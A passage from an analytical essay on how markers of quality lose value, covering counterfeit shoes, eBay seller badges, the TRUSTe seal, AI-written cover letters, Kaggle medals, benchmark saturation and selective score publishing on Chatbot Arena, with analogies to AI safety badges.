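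The dishwasher's score as a predictor of income was 72.2% in 1992 and 69.9% in 2016, though few people outside a household ever see the machine. Bertrand and Kamenica suggest that poorer households lack dishwashers because they can't afford them or have no room for them. A good can therefore predict income well even if nobody buys it to impress others, so the iPhone's score alone doesn't prove that people bought iPhones for status.

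### Fake shoes in China

Counterfeits are harder to study because sellers hide them and tend to copy popular brands. If brands with many fakes also sell well, the fakes may have increased sales, or counterfeiters may have picked those brands because they already sold well. Ideally, an experimenter would choose at random which brands to counterfeit.

Qian (2011), in *Counterfeiters*, used a change in Chinese enforcement as a natural experiment. Around 1995, a series of accidents with substandard food, drugs, gas and other products led China's quality inspectorate to concentrate on those industries and cut footwear's share of its resources from 10–12% to 2%. Before the change, the median brand in Qian's sample of 31 had no recorded counterfeits. Afterwards, the average was 857,100 fake pairs a year.

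The change affected the whole industry at once, so comparing sales before and after it would confuse the effect of fakes with other changes in the Chinese economy. Qian therefore also compared how sales changed at brands that had good relations with the inspectorate, and so got more help against counterfeiters, with how they changed at brands that didn't. Qian measured relations mainly by the number of working days a brand had waited for ISO certification. Waiting times had almost no correlation with a brand's product quality, size or sales, but they were closely related to whether managers and officials had studied or worked at the same places. Brands that had waited longer suffered more counterfeiting after 1995, while some of the better protected brands had no fakes at all.

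This design assumes that good relations with officials affected sales only by keeping fakes away. Officials can help a company in other ways, and that help might also have become more valuable after 1995. The weak correlation between waiting times and sales makes this possibility less of a worry but doesn't rule it out.

Each brand sorted its shoes into three levels of quality, and fakes had a different effect on each.

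| Quality of genuine shoe | Average price | Estimated effect of fakes on pairs sold |
|---|---|---|
| High | $43 | 63% more |
| Middle | $27 | no clear change |
| Low | $17 | 53% fewer |

Qian's explanation is that fakes both advertise a brand and take customers from it. Counterfeiters copied the look of every quality level but used the same poor materials, such as synthetic leather, for all of them. A fake was therefore a close substitute for the cheapest genuine shoe but a poor substitute for the best one. Fakes worn on the street also made people aware of the brand, and those who cared about quality bought from the top of the range.

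Fakes helped most where a brand had most to gain from being noticed, as they should if they work as advertising. Sales of high-end shoes roughly doubled for brands that China's trademark office had not yet recognized as well known when the fakes arrived, and rose by about 26% for recognized brands. The gains were also larger for dress shoes, women's high boots and shoes designed for young people. Qian calculated that fakes accounted for about 29% of the increase in the value of high-end sales.

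The benefit was greatest soon after the fakes arrived and faded after several years, so a study that stopped after a year or two would have overstated it. The losses in the other two quality levels were large and long-lasting. Qian suggests that some buyers eventually blamed the brand for the poor quality of the fakes. If so, the copies first made the name better known and later made it weaker evidence of a good shoe.

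### How the genuine brands responded

The companies set up their own offices to find counterfeiters and report them. *Impacts of Entry by Counterfeiters* (Qian, 2008) found that brands with less government protection also introduced improved products, took over shops and charged higher prices. These measures reduced sales of fakes. The better-protected companies, which did not face large-scale counterfeiting, made no comparable improvements to their shoes.

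*Brand Management and Strategies Against Counterfeits* (Qian, 2012) explains why a shoe brand might raise prices when cheap counterfeits arrive. Part of the increase pays for better shoes, and part serves as evidence that the shoes are genuine. A counterfeiter who charges the same high price loses every customer who can recognize a fake, since those customers will buy a fake only if it is cheap. If there are enough of them, the counterfeiter does better by charging a low price, which reveals the fake to everyone else. The tactic fails if hardly anyone can recognize a fake. In the Chinese data, prices rose mainly for products with poor-quality fakes, as the model predicts.

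The same model separates two kinds of deception. A seller may deceive a buyer into thinking that a fake is real, or a buyer may knowingly wear a fake to deceive other people. For the second kind, Qian compares what a customer gets from each product:

genuine: value of its quality + prestige − price

fake: value of its quality + λ × prestige − price

Here λ is the chance that other people don't recognize the fake. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer values a genuine shoe's quality at 60, a fake's quality at 20 and prestige at 50, and that the genuine shoe's price is 80 and the fake's is 20. After subtracting the price, the genuine shoe is worth 30 to the customer and the fake is worth 50λ, so the customer buys the fake if λ is above 0.6. If the brand adds details that counterfeiters can't copy well and λ falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the fake's net value falls from 40 to 20 and the customer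 buys the genuine shoe, even though it is no more comfortable or durable than before.

The brands appear to have followed this logic. Qian, Gong and Chen (2013), in *Untangling Searchable and Experiential Quality Responses to Counterfeits*, distinguish qualities a buyer can see before paying, such as appearance, from those a buyer discovers through use. They predict that a brand facing counterfeits will improve the visible qualities more, and the qualities discovered through use less, than it would as a monopoly. UBC News reports that, in the data on the 31 Chinese brands, companies used fancier materials and greatly improved the appearance of their shoes, without a corresponding improvement in how well they functioned.

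This may be fine for fashion, since people enjoy good-looking shoes. But Qian told UBC News that consumers would be worse off if counterfeiters drove drug companies to waste money on the appearance of their products. An AI safety badge is more like a drug than a shoe in this respect. If developers responded to worthless copies of a badge by producing more impressive documents, customers might recognize the genuine badge more easily but not get a safer product. The research covers only footwear, so applying it to AI badges is an analogy.

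The shoe market also resembles the market for certificates more than the market for handbags worn to impress strangers does, because sellers of fake shoes often deceive the buyer. In national surveys that Qian cites, 70% of people who had bought counterfeit footwear thought it was genuine. In the model in the journal version of *Untangling Searchable and Experiential Quality Responses to Counterfeits*, counterfeiters can profit by passing as the real brand only when buyers believe fakes are rare. This limits counterfeiting, but buyers who become too suspicious may stop buying the genuine product as well.

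### Judging the bag by its owner

People often judge a handbag's owner by the bag, and Renee Gosline, a marketing researcher at MIT, found that the owner also affects how they judge the bag. *The real thing?* (Dizikes, 2009) describes an experiment in which people saw two dozen photographs of luxury handbags, some genuine and some counterfeit. Half showed a bag on a shelf, and half showed someone carrying it in public.

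Before seeing any photographs, owners of genuine luxury goods rated their confidence in spotting a fake at 6.2 out of 7 and said they would pay $786 for a real bag. When they saw photographs of bags on shelves, their confidence fell to 3.1 and the average price they offered fell to $403. When the photographs showed a person carrying the bag, the figures were 6.1 and $783. Their comments indicated that they were checking whether the carrier looked like someone who would own such a bag.

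Observers who judge a bag by its owner's appearance can easily be wrong, however confident they are. They will accept a fake carried by someone who looks rich, and may doubt a genuine bag carried by someone who looks poor. And if they accept a bag only when everything else about the owner already suggests wealth, the bag itself adds little evidence. Goffman's clusters of symbols have the same drawback. They make a single fake less useful, but they also deny credit to people who have acquired the quality and don't yet display the other symbols.

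The experiment also suggests why counterfeits haven't ruined luxury brands. Customers keep paying high prices partly because they believe that they, and people like them, can spot a fake in social settings. This belief can benefit a brand even if it is false.

In a second study, Gosline interviewed hundreds of people who had knowingly bought fake luxury goods, many of them at "purse parties" held to sell fakes. Within two years, 46% had bought the genuine version of the same product, even though other people couldn't necessarily tell the difference. The fake may have worked as a trial version for these customers, which would fit the extra high-end sales in China. But they were already interested in the brand, and without a comparison group, nobody knows how many would have bought the genuine version anyway.

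### Markers for a smaller audience

When fakes or cheap versions spread, people can also move to markers that fewer observers recognize. Lycett predicted a similar shift for phones in The Irish Times, saying that people would turn to smaller, more expensive and more exclusive models to set themselves apart. The iPhone's record in 2016 fits the prediction about expense, although the phone was hardly exclusive.

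How well a subtle marker works depends on what its audience knows. Qian cites a 2010 study by Berger and Ward which found that customers of higher-tier and lower-tier luxury brands differ in the expertise needed to recognize the brand. Suppose one stranger in ten can identify an expensive bag without a logo, but eight in ten of the owner's friends can. The bag will impress few strangers. That hardly matters to an owner who cares mainly about friends, and it gives a buyer who wants to impress strangers little reason to get a copy. Learning to recognize such markers also takes time, which gives them some of the protection that Goffman attributed to cultivated skills.

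The drawback is that most people learn nothing from it. That may suit the owner of a bag, but it would defeat the purpose of a public safety badge, which is to inform customers who can't judge the product for themselves. Technical evidence that only specialists can interpret might still be useful to a regulator or a large corporate customer with its own experts.

### Do fakes destroy a marker's value?

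Qian found that counterfeits increased sales of the best genuine shoes for several years, especially for little-known brands, while sales of cheaper genuine shoes fell by half. A company could therefore gain or lose overall, depending on how much of its business was at each end of the range.

But sales don't measure how informative a marker is. Qian's data cover the number of pairs sold and the prices paid, not the wearers' incomes. Suppose 1,000 rich people and 100 poor people own a brand's genuine shoes. Fakes then make the brand famous, so 600 more rich people buy genuine pairs and 3,000 poor people buy copies. The company's sales have risen, but observers who can't tell copies from genuine shoes now see the brand on 1,600 rich people and 3,100 poor people. The shoe results are therefore compatible with severe debasement, just as a luxury brand in the maximalist model can earn more while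 becoming a less reliable sign of wealth.

The evidence supports the prediction that counterfeiting depends on inspection. Fakes surged when the government moved its inspectors elsewhere, they surged most for brands with poor access to officials, and the companies' own enforcement reduced them. As predicted, fakes also pushed genuine producers towards features that are harder to copy, though the producers chose features buyers could see.

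The evidence on replacement is more mixed. The Chinese companies launched new products after other people had debased the old ones, and the prices of genuine goods rose. This is closer to the imitation that Pesendorfer's critics described than to his fashion cycle, in which the designer debases the old design. Phones fit the model of relative cost somewhat better. When ordinary phones get cheaper, everyone can buy one more easily, but a more expensive phone can still separate rich from poor.

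Phones also don't fit the prediction that a nearly universal marker provides no information. Almost everyone has a smartphone, and people without one are much more likely to be poor. The prediction assumed that people keep acquiring such a marker only because others penalize them for lacking it, but a phone is useful even if nobody else sees it. A badge that does nothing except certify its holder would be a better test of the prediction.

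## Field studies of badges and credentials in online markets

The badge eBay gives to reliable sellers does almost nothing except certify them. Buyers care about it only as evidence that goods will arrive on time and match their description. That makes it a better comparison for an AI safety badge than a handbag, which is also useful in itself. eBay also records listings, sales and complaints, so researchers can measure how buyers respond to the badge and, to some extent, how good its holders are.

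### What buyers will pay for a badge

eBay buyers can't inspect the goods or meet the seller, and they pay before anything arrives. They can rate the seller afterwards, and eBay publishes the averages, but many sellers have similarly high ones. In 2009 eBay introduced a "top rated seller" badge. To qualify, a British seller needed at least 100 sales or £2,000 of revenue in the previous year, 98% positive feedback, an average of at least 4.6 out of 5 for things such as delivery and communication, and almost no ratings of 1 or 2. Only eBay could track how often a seller received ratings that low, so buyers couldn't easily work out from the public scores who would qualify.

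Sellers with the badge may sell more because they are better sellers. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2014) addresses this problem by comparing near-identical listings in which one seller offered the same item under the same title at the same price, sometimes with the badge and sometimes without it. eBay reviewed sellers on the 20th of each month, so a seller who had just crossed the threshold gained or lost the badge overnight, even if the service had hardly changed. The data covered 16.3 million listings by 22,801 sellers.

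The badge raised the chance of a sale by 2.2 percentage points from a base of 27%, an increase of about 8%. Part of this came from eBay placing badge-holders higher in search results. After Elfenbein and colleagues allowed for how often each listing appeared in searches, the increase was 7%. They calculated that buyers would pay about 89p more for a typical item, or nearly 7% of its price, if the seller had the badge.

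The effect was about a third weaker in product categories where 31% of listings had the badge than in categories where 14% did. Debasement is one possible explanation, but eBay applied the same criteria in every category, and Elfenbein and colleagues offer another. Where few sellers qualify, buyers have more reason to worry about the average seller, so the badge changes their opinion more. The worked example about AI developers had the same pattern, with the badge changing a customer's estimate much less where most developers were careful. An eBay badge can therefore be worth less to its holder because most sellers are reliable, rather than because unreliable ones have obtained it. Sales data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a researcher would also need to know how often badge-holders let buyers down in each category.

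The badge also had a smaller effect for sellers with long track records. Its effect was 30% smaller for a seller at the 75th percentile of feedback than for one at the 25th. This fits the idea behind countersignalling that a badge matters less when observers have other information. The result doesn't show whether the best sellers would choose to go without the badge, because eBay puts it on all of their listings.

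Some of the extra sales would otherwise have gone to other sellers. When the share of listings with a badge in a category rose by 10 percentage points, an unbadged seller's chance of selling an item fell by 0.4 percentage points, and a badged seller's fell by nearly twice as much. The badge was therefore partly positional, in that sellers lost some of its benefit when rivals earned it too.

### Raising the standard

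eBay's top rated badge replaced an older one, called Powerseller, that was easier to earn. Sellers qualified for Powerseller mainly by selling at least 100 items or $1,000 worth of goods a month and keeping their average ratings high. According to a senior director at eBay, the programme gave bigger fee discounts to sellers with more sales, mostly regardless of their service, while buyers took the badge to mean that eBay endorsed the seller. The new badge added strict limits on very low ratings and on disputes with buyers. In *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (2018), later published as *Raising the Bar* (2023), Hui, Saeedi and colleagues studied how the switch affected existing sellers and those who joined afterwards.

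Making a badge harder to earn can raise the average quality of both the sellers who have it and those who don't, even if no seller changes. Suppose a market has equal numbers of excellent, decent and poor sellers, with quality scores of 90, 70 and 40. If excellent and decent sellers both hold the badge, holders average 80 and non-holders average 40. If only excellent sellers hold it, holders average 90 and non-holders average 55. Buyers who know this will pay more to both groups. Excellent newcomers then have more reason to enter the market, because the badge they expect to earn is worth more. Poor newcomers do too, because buyers can no longer tell them from decent sellers. Decent sellers lose out unless they can improve enough to qualify.

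The same rules removed many badges in some product categories and few in others, so Hui and colleagues could compare about 400 categories. A 10% larger fall in the share of badged sellers led to 3% more new sellers in the first three to six months. That difference then faded, but the average quality of new sellers rose and stayed higher. As the model predicts, more of the new sellers were in the top or bottom fifth for quality. Existing sellers hardly changed, except for those who lost the badge and won it back within three months by improving their service.

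Sellers who kept a badge after the switch were better than those who lost one, and the new badge brought its holders more sales than the old one had. This supports the prediction that a stricter requirement leaves fewer but better holders. However, eBay changed the type of evidence as well as the threshold, by using its records of disputes, which nobody else could see, for the first time. If it had only raised the sales target, the badge would have gone to bigger sellers, who might have been no more reliable. A higher threshold helps only if good sellers can meet it more easily than bad ones.

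eBay later redesigned the badge again because it thought buyers' ratings were unfair to sellers. A courier strike, for example, could cost a seller the badge. The new criteria relied on eBay's own records, such as tracking data and unresolved claims. Sifat and Alam, in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, a 2026 article, summarize research on this change by Xiang Hui, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu. Sellers improved on the new measures, especially near the cutoffs, where they learned to do just enough to keep the badge. The badge influenced buyers more in categories where eBay's measures were closely related to buyers' satisfaction, and less where they weren't.

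A seller who ships faster to keep a badge gives buyers faster shipping, so meeting the threshold isn't cheating. But sellers may neglect whatever eBay doesn't measure, and the researchers recommend that platforms watch for this. They also found that fewer than 1% of buyers looked at the more detailed ratings on sellers' profile pages. If AI companies' customers behave the same way, few will read the scope of a certificate, and most will rely on the badge alone.

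### Adverse selection and the TRUSTe seal

eBay takes a share of each sale, so it has a reason to keep buyers' trust. Many certifiers instead earn their money from the organisations they certify. TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of online privacy seals in the 2000s, charged websites up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay were among the companies that displayed its seal. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection agency, had endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

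A certifier that checks little can suffer from *adverse selection*, which occurs when an offer attracts the people the offerer least wants. Bad drivers, for example, may want more car insurance than good drivers do. Similarly, if a seal is easy to get, dubious websites may be keener to apply than trusted ones, because looking respectable may win them many customers, while a site that people already trust gains little.

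In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular websites. He judged their trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a separate email address and counted the messages that arrived. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware, which secretly tracks users. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this in the paper.

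The table uses Edelman's results for TRUSTe and for BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which is a network of local organizations that handle complaints about businesses. The last column gives each seal's likelihood ratio, calculated from Edelman's counts.

| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy certified sites | Share of certified sites that were untrustworthy | Share of other sites that were untrustworthy | Likelihood ratio |
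|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.4 |

A ratio of 0.45 means that the TRUSTe seal was more than twice as common among untrustworthy sites as among trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less for having the seal, although about 95% of certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests. The seal remained a bad sign after Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. It was also a bad sign among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which matters because complex sites have more ways to fail the tests.

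The seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 1.8% of its members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation and that users were slow to notice when worse sites joined. This fits the prediction that holders keep their advantage longer when observers seldom learn the holders' true quality. For example, someone who gets more junk mail after visiting dozens of sites may never learn which site caused it.

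### Who pays the certifier

TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site. Edelman found little sign of strict enforcement. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, so fees can't be the whole explanation. Edelman attributes its better results to stricter checks. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. But these checks were slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new ones. A certifier may struggle to compete if it does more work than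 its rivals for a similar fee.

The evidence in BBBOnLine's favour is weak. Only three of the sites it certified in the sample were untrustworthy, and its advantage over uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate was that certified sites did worse than uncertified ones, though not significantly. Edelman's data are therefore better evidence that a lax seal can fail than that a strict one works.

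TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be true and the seal could still suffer from adverse selection, because a rejection rate is hard to interpret without knowing who applied. Suppose that 17 of every 100 applicants are untrustworthy and the certifier turns away 12 of them. Five of the 88 sites it certifies, or 5.7%, are then untrustworthy, which is about the rate that Edelman found.

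TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes condemned sites unfairly. This argument is stronger, because the two organisations measured different things. TRUSTe's programme covered how a site disclosed and used personal information, but didn't limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. The privacy policy of one certified site, Maxmoolah, allowed it to share users' email addresses, and a single sign-up led to 485 emails in a week. The seal could therefore be accurate about what it covered and still mislead visitors who took it as evidence that a site was trustworthy in general.

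Edelman had singled out four sites certified by TRUSTe. TRUSTe replied that two of them, including Maxmoolah, were no longer in the programme and that a third had appeared on its member list by mistake. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had held the seal for more than 13 months and that the mistaken listing had lasted for at least 17. TRUSTe also pointed out that it had expelled Gratis Internet, which the New York Attorney General later sued. Removing a bad member shows that a certifier enforces some of its rules, but it doesn't help people who relied on the seal before then.

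In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled and agreed to pay $200,000. The case supports Edelman's criticism of TRUSTe's enforcement, but it doesn't confirm the 5.4% figure because it was about missed reviews, not whether certified sites were worse than others.

### Cover letters that AI can write

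A marker can also lose value when new technology makes it easier to produce, even if the rules haven't been relaxed. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did this to job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied short cover letters on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for small online jobs. Their data covered about 61,000 programming jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the site added a tool that writes an application with one click, and employers can't see who has used it.

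Galdin and Silbert used an AI model to score each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it engaged with the particular job. A letter got no credit for engagement if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. They also measured how long the worker took to apply after opening the job advertisement.

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their letters got higher scores for them and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Each extra point on the letter's score was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of that outcome. Employers couldn't see how long an applicant had spent, but the letter gave them some evidence. A letter that scored one standard deviation higher was associated with the same increase in the chance of being hired as a bid $25.67 lower, in a sample where bids ranged from $30 to $250.

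Letters from the site's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. Among users of the tool, those who took longer had lower scores. In the final months of the data, a letter's score no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well, with or without controls for other information about the applicant. The time a worker had spent still predicted this, but employers could no longer infer that time from the letter.

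Employers responded by paying less attention to letters, and the value of a better letter fell from $25.67 to $14.85. They still favoured applicants for something that had apparently stopped predicting their work, as one would expect if employers learn slowly. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could see the performance only of workers who got a job, and there were only 1,659 of them in the later period. Employers may also have hired workers with poor letters for some other strength.

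To estimate how the loss of information could affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters conveyed nothing. The simulated employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert didn't observe these changes on Freelancer.com. Employers in the simulation ended up less than 1% better off overall, because lower wages made up for hiring less able people. Able workers lost the most because they could no longer show that they were worth a higher price.

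*Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most, and the model of relative cost predicts that a marker will lose value in this way. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. According to Vaccari, a second study of cover letters, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) by Cui, Dias and Ye, found that employers shifted their attention to work histories. Employers can also collect evidence that is harder to imitate. In the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering a full contract.

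### Medals for tested performance

Kaggle is a website that runs data science competitions. Entrants build programs that make predictions, and Kaggle scores the predictions against hidden answers. The highest-ranked entrants win medals, which count towards lifetime titles such as Master and Grandmaster. Members display these titles as professional credentials. AI can now write much of the code entrants need, and Kaggle allows them to use it.

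Yao (2026), in *Stranded Credentials*, tested whether medals still predicted how well people would do in later competitions. The study covered 444,698 entries by 197,561 people in 214 competitions from 2018 to 2025, and compared entrants only with others in the same competition. Before ChatGPT's release, people who had won one medal in the past year finished on average 10 to 12 percentile points higher than people who hadn't. Medals more than a year old predicted very little.

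Recent medals lost at most about a quarter of their predictive weight after AI tools spread. The size of the loss depended on the type of competition and on whether Yao also considered the rest of the entrant's record. Lifetime titles were never a precise guide to how someone would do. They explained 5.9% of the variation in performance within competitions before ChatGPT and 4.7% from 2023 onwards, a drop of about a fifth.

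One group of medals did much worse. Kaggle has two main types of competition: an older type in which entrants upload their predictions, and a newer type in which they submit a program that Kaggle runs on hidden data. The table converts Yao's estimates into the average advantage of having one medal of any age over having none, adjusted for medals of the other type and the number of competitions entered.

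| Where the medal came from | Advantage before ChatGPT | Advantage from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded predictions | 4.6 percentile points | 0.8 percentile points |
| Programs run by Kaggle | 4.5 percentile points | 6.0 percentile points |

Kaggle had begun to phase out upload competitions before ChatGPT existed, so the fall in the first row can't be attributed to AI alone. Kaggle held 26 upload competitions in 2016 and only three in 2024, so few people were winning new upload medals and the existing ones were getting old. Yao estimates that ageing alone explains about half of the fall, and that changes in what medals of a given age predicted explain about a quarter. The method couldn't clearly assign the rest. Among people who competed both before and after the change, the fall was only a third as large.

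### Why the medals lasted better than the letters

With AI, a job applicant can now submit an excellent letter without the ability that such letters used to indicate. A Kaggle entrant who uses AI still has to make accurate predictions, which polished writing doesn't improve, and has to beat other people who can use the same tools. Medals go to the highest-ranked entrants, so an improvement in everyone's work doesn't produce many more winners. In terms of Spence's model, AI made a good letter much easier for weak applicants to produce, but it didn't make a high rank easy to earn.

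The two studies are hard to compare because Freelancer.com and Kaggle attract different people and the studies measured different outcomes. Medals were also used to predict success at the same activity in which they were won, which is easier than predicting from a letter how well someone will write software. The Kaggle study doesn't show how good medallists are without AI, because they could use it both when they won their medals and when they competed again. A recent medal may therefore be evidence of how well someone works with AI tools. Employers may want to know that, but it isn't necessarily the skill that a medal indicated in 2018.

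For AI badges, the closest equivalent of the cover letter is a document such as a well-written safety policy, which a developer can produce without following it. A score from a test whose answers the developer hasn't seen is more like a medal. This comparison is an inference from two labour markets. A safety test is also useful only if it measures the risks that customers care about.

The Kaggle results also suggest that even a well-tested badge needs a date. From 2023 to 2025, 26% of the entries by people with lifetime titles came from people who hadn't won a medal in the past year, yet their titles looked the same as those of recent medalists. Yao found that an index weighted toward recent medals identified the top quarter of entrants better than the titles did, although the titles were better at finding the very best performers when only a tenth could be chosen. An AI developer can replace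 its model within months, so a badge based on tests of the old model could become outdated even faster than a medal, without anyone having faked it or lowered the standard.

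## Capability benchmark scores

Kaggle ranks entrants separately in each competition, using answers they haven't seen. AI developers mostly advertise their models' abilities with scores on fixed tests, which they may use for years. These scores can stop distinguishing between models for two reasons.

Suppose one model scores 90% on a programming test when all its rivals score below 60%. A year later, five models score about 90%. If all five can now solve such problems, the score is still good evidence of that ability, but no longer evidence that a model is better than its rivals. Alternatively, some of the five may have reached 90% without the ability, for example because their training data included the answers. The score is then debased as evidence of the ability itself. The scores are the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell which has happened.

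### How to measure saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text-only benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate reliably and are near the highest score any model has reached. It doesn't use human performance as the ceiling, because good human baselines are often missing and a test may still separate models that all outperform people.

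Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the *standard error* of that gap, which is roughly how large a gap chance alone would typically produce:

R = (score of first model − score of fifth model) / standard error of the gap

S = exp(−R²)

If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to its standard error, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when S is at least 0.9.

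The standard error depends on the number of questions, because luck matters less in a longer test. If the scores are *s*₁ and *s*₅ and the test has *m* questions, then

standard error = √[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m*]

However, Akhtar and colleagues normally use the square root of the number of questions for *m*, rather than the number itself. This choice determines the result for a test with 10,000 questions on which the first model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%.

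| Value of *m* in the formula | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (test length ignored) | 40 points | 0.05 | 0.998 | Very high |
| 100 (the square root, used by default) | 4.0 points | 0.49 | 0.78 | High |
| 10,000 (the full test) | 0.40 points | 4.9 | Almost 0 | Very low |

The first model answered 200 more questions correctly than the fifth. If the 10,000 questions are a fair sample of the skill, chance would almost never produce a gap that large between equally good models. The default version of the index still labels the benchmark highly saturated.

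Akhtar and colleagues shrink the sample because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the full counts would give the largest tests tiny standard errors. But a large test is supposed to measure small differences more precisely. A better reason to shrink the sample is that some errors don't get smaller as a test gets longer. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, for instance, adding more questions of the same kind won't help. Using the square root roughly allows for such errors but doesn't estimate their size.

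The allowance matters more for longer benchmarks. With scores around 90%, the default index classes a 100-question benchmark as highly saturated if the top five models are within about 7.6 points of each other. A conventional significance test would need a gap of about 7.9 points to tell the first and fifth apart, so the two methods nearly agree. For a 10,000-question benchmark, the index's cutoff is 2.4 points and the significance test's is 0.8, so a gap of 1 or 2 points would count as high saturation even though the significance test could detect it.

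Akhtar and colleagues recalculated their results using the full number of questions. The benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

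A more basic problem is that many published comparisons don't account for uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A customer who reads that one model beat another by half a point often can't tell whether the lead could be due to chance.

### Which benchmarks saturate

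By the default index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 in the very high category. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This difference is small, and the trend was not statistically significant. However, in a regression that considered several properties together, age and the number of test questions had the most consistent links with saturation.

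The sample may understate the effect of age. Akhtar and colleagues left out benchmarks without up-to-date scores, and developers have little reason to keep reporting results on an old test that every good model passes. The old benchmarks in the study are partly the ones that remained useful. The link with test length is partly built into the index. For the same 2-point gap, the default formula gives an S of 0.98 to a test with 100 questions and 0.78 to one with 10,000.

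Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated in a simple comparison, but they also tended to be older. Once Akhtar and colleagues controlled for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22 and not statistically significant. The correlation between saturation and the number of company reports that used a benchmark was only 0.05. These results count against a simple account in which benchmarks stop working because many developers adopt them, much as handbags lose their value when they become popular.

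The evidence is too weak to rule out that account. A study of 60 benchmarks can easily miss a modest correlation, and nearly all of these benchmarks were already popular. Those taken from company reports, for example, had to appear in at least five reports. A study that included obscure benchmarks might find a clearer link. Developers may also work hard to improve their scores on a few tests that customers watch closely, and a count of reports doesn't measure that effort.

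The study also found no evidence that keeping test questions private slows saturation. Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. Secrecy can't stop models from improving, so a private test will also saturate once all the leading models really do well on it. Even then, its scores may be more trustworthy than those of a public test that still spreads models out.

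Several other precautions made no clear difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice questions. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks seemed less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, although age differences make this comparison uncertain too.

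The index also doesn't show why scores are close together. If the top five models all score around 30%, S may be high even though no model has mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues call this *stagnation* and point out that a new type of model could spread the scores out again. When scores are close to 100%, the index is the same whether the models learned the skill or memorized the answers. If a valid test saturates because models have mastered the task, that is good news, and the benchmark has served its purpose.

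### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, has no answer key for models to memorize. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Developers can still influence the result by choosing which models' scores to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased versions under code names and published a score only for the version they chose. The researchers collected about 5,900 Arena comparisons between January and March 2025, asking the models who had made them. On the main leaderboard, they identified 27 private versions from Meta just before it released Llama 4,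 10 from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the Arena, and they disclosed this.

Choosing the best of several versions can raise a score in two ways. Each version's score includes some luck, so the top one has probably been luckier than average. The versions may also differ in how much visitors really like them. Singh and colleagues approximate the expected gain over an average version as

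gain ≈ √(σ²ₜᵣᵤₑ + σ²ₙₒᵢₛₑ) × √(2 ln N)

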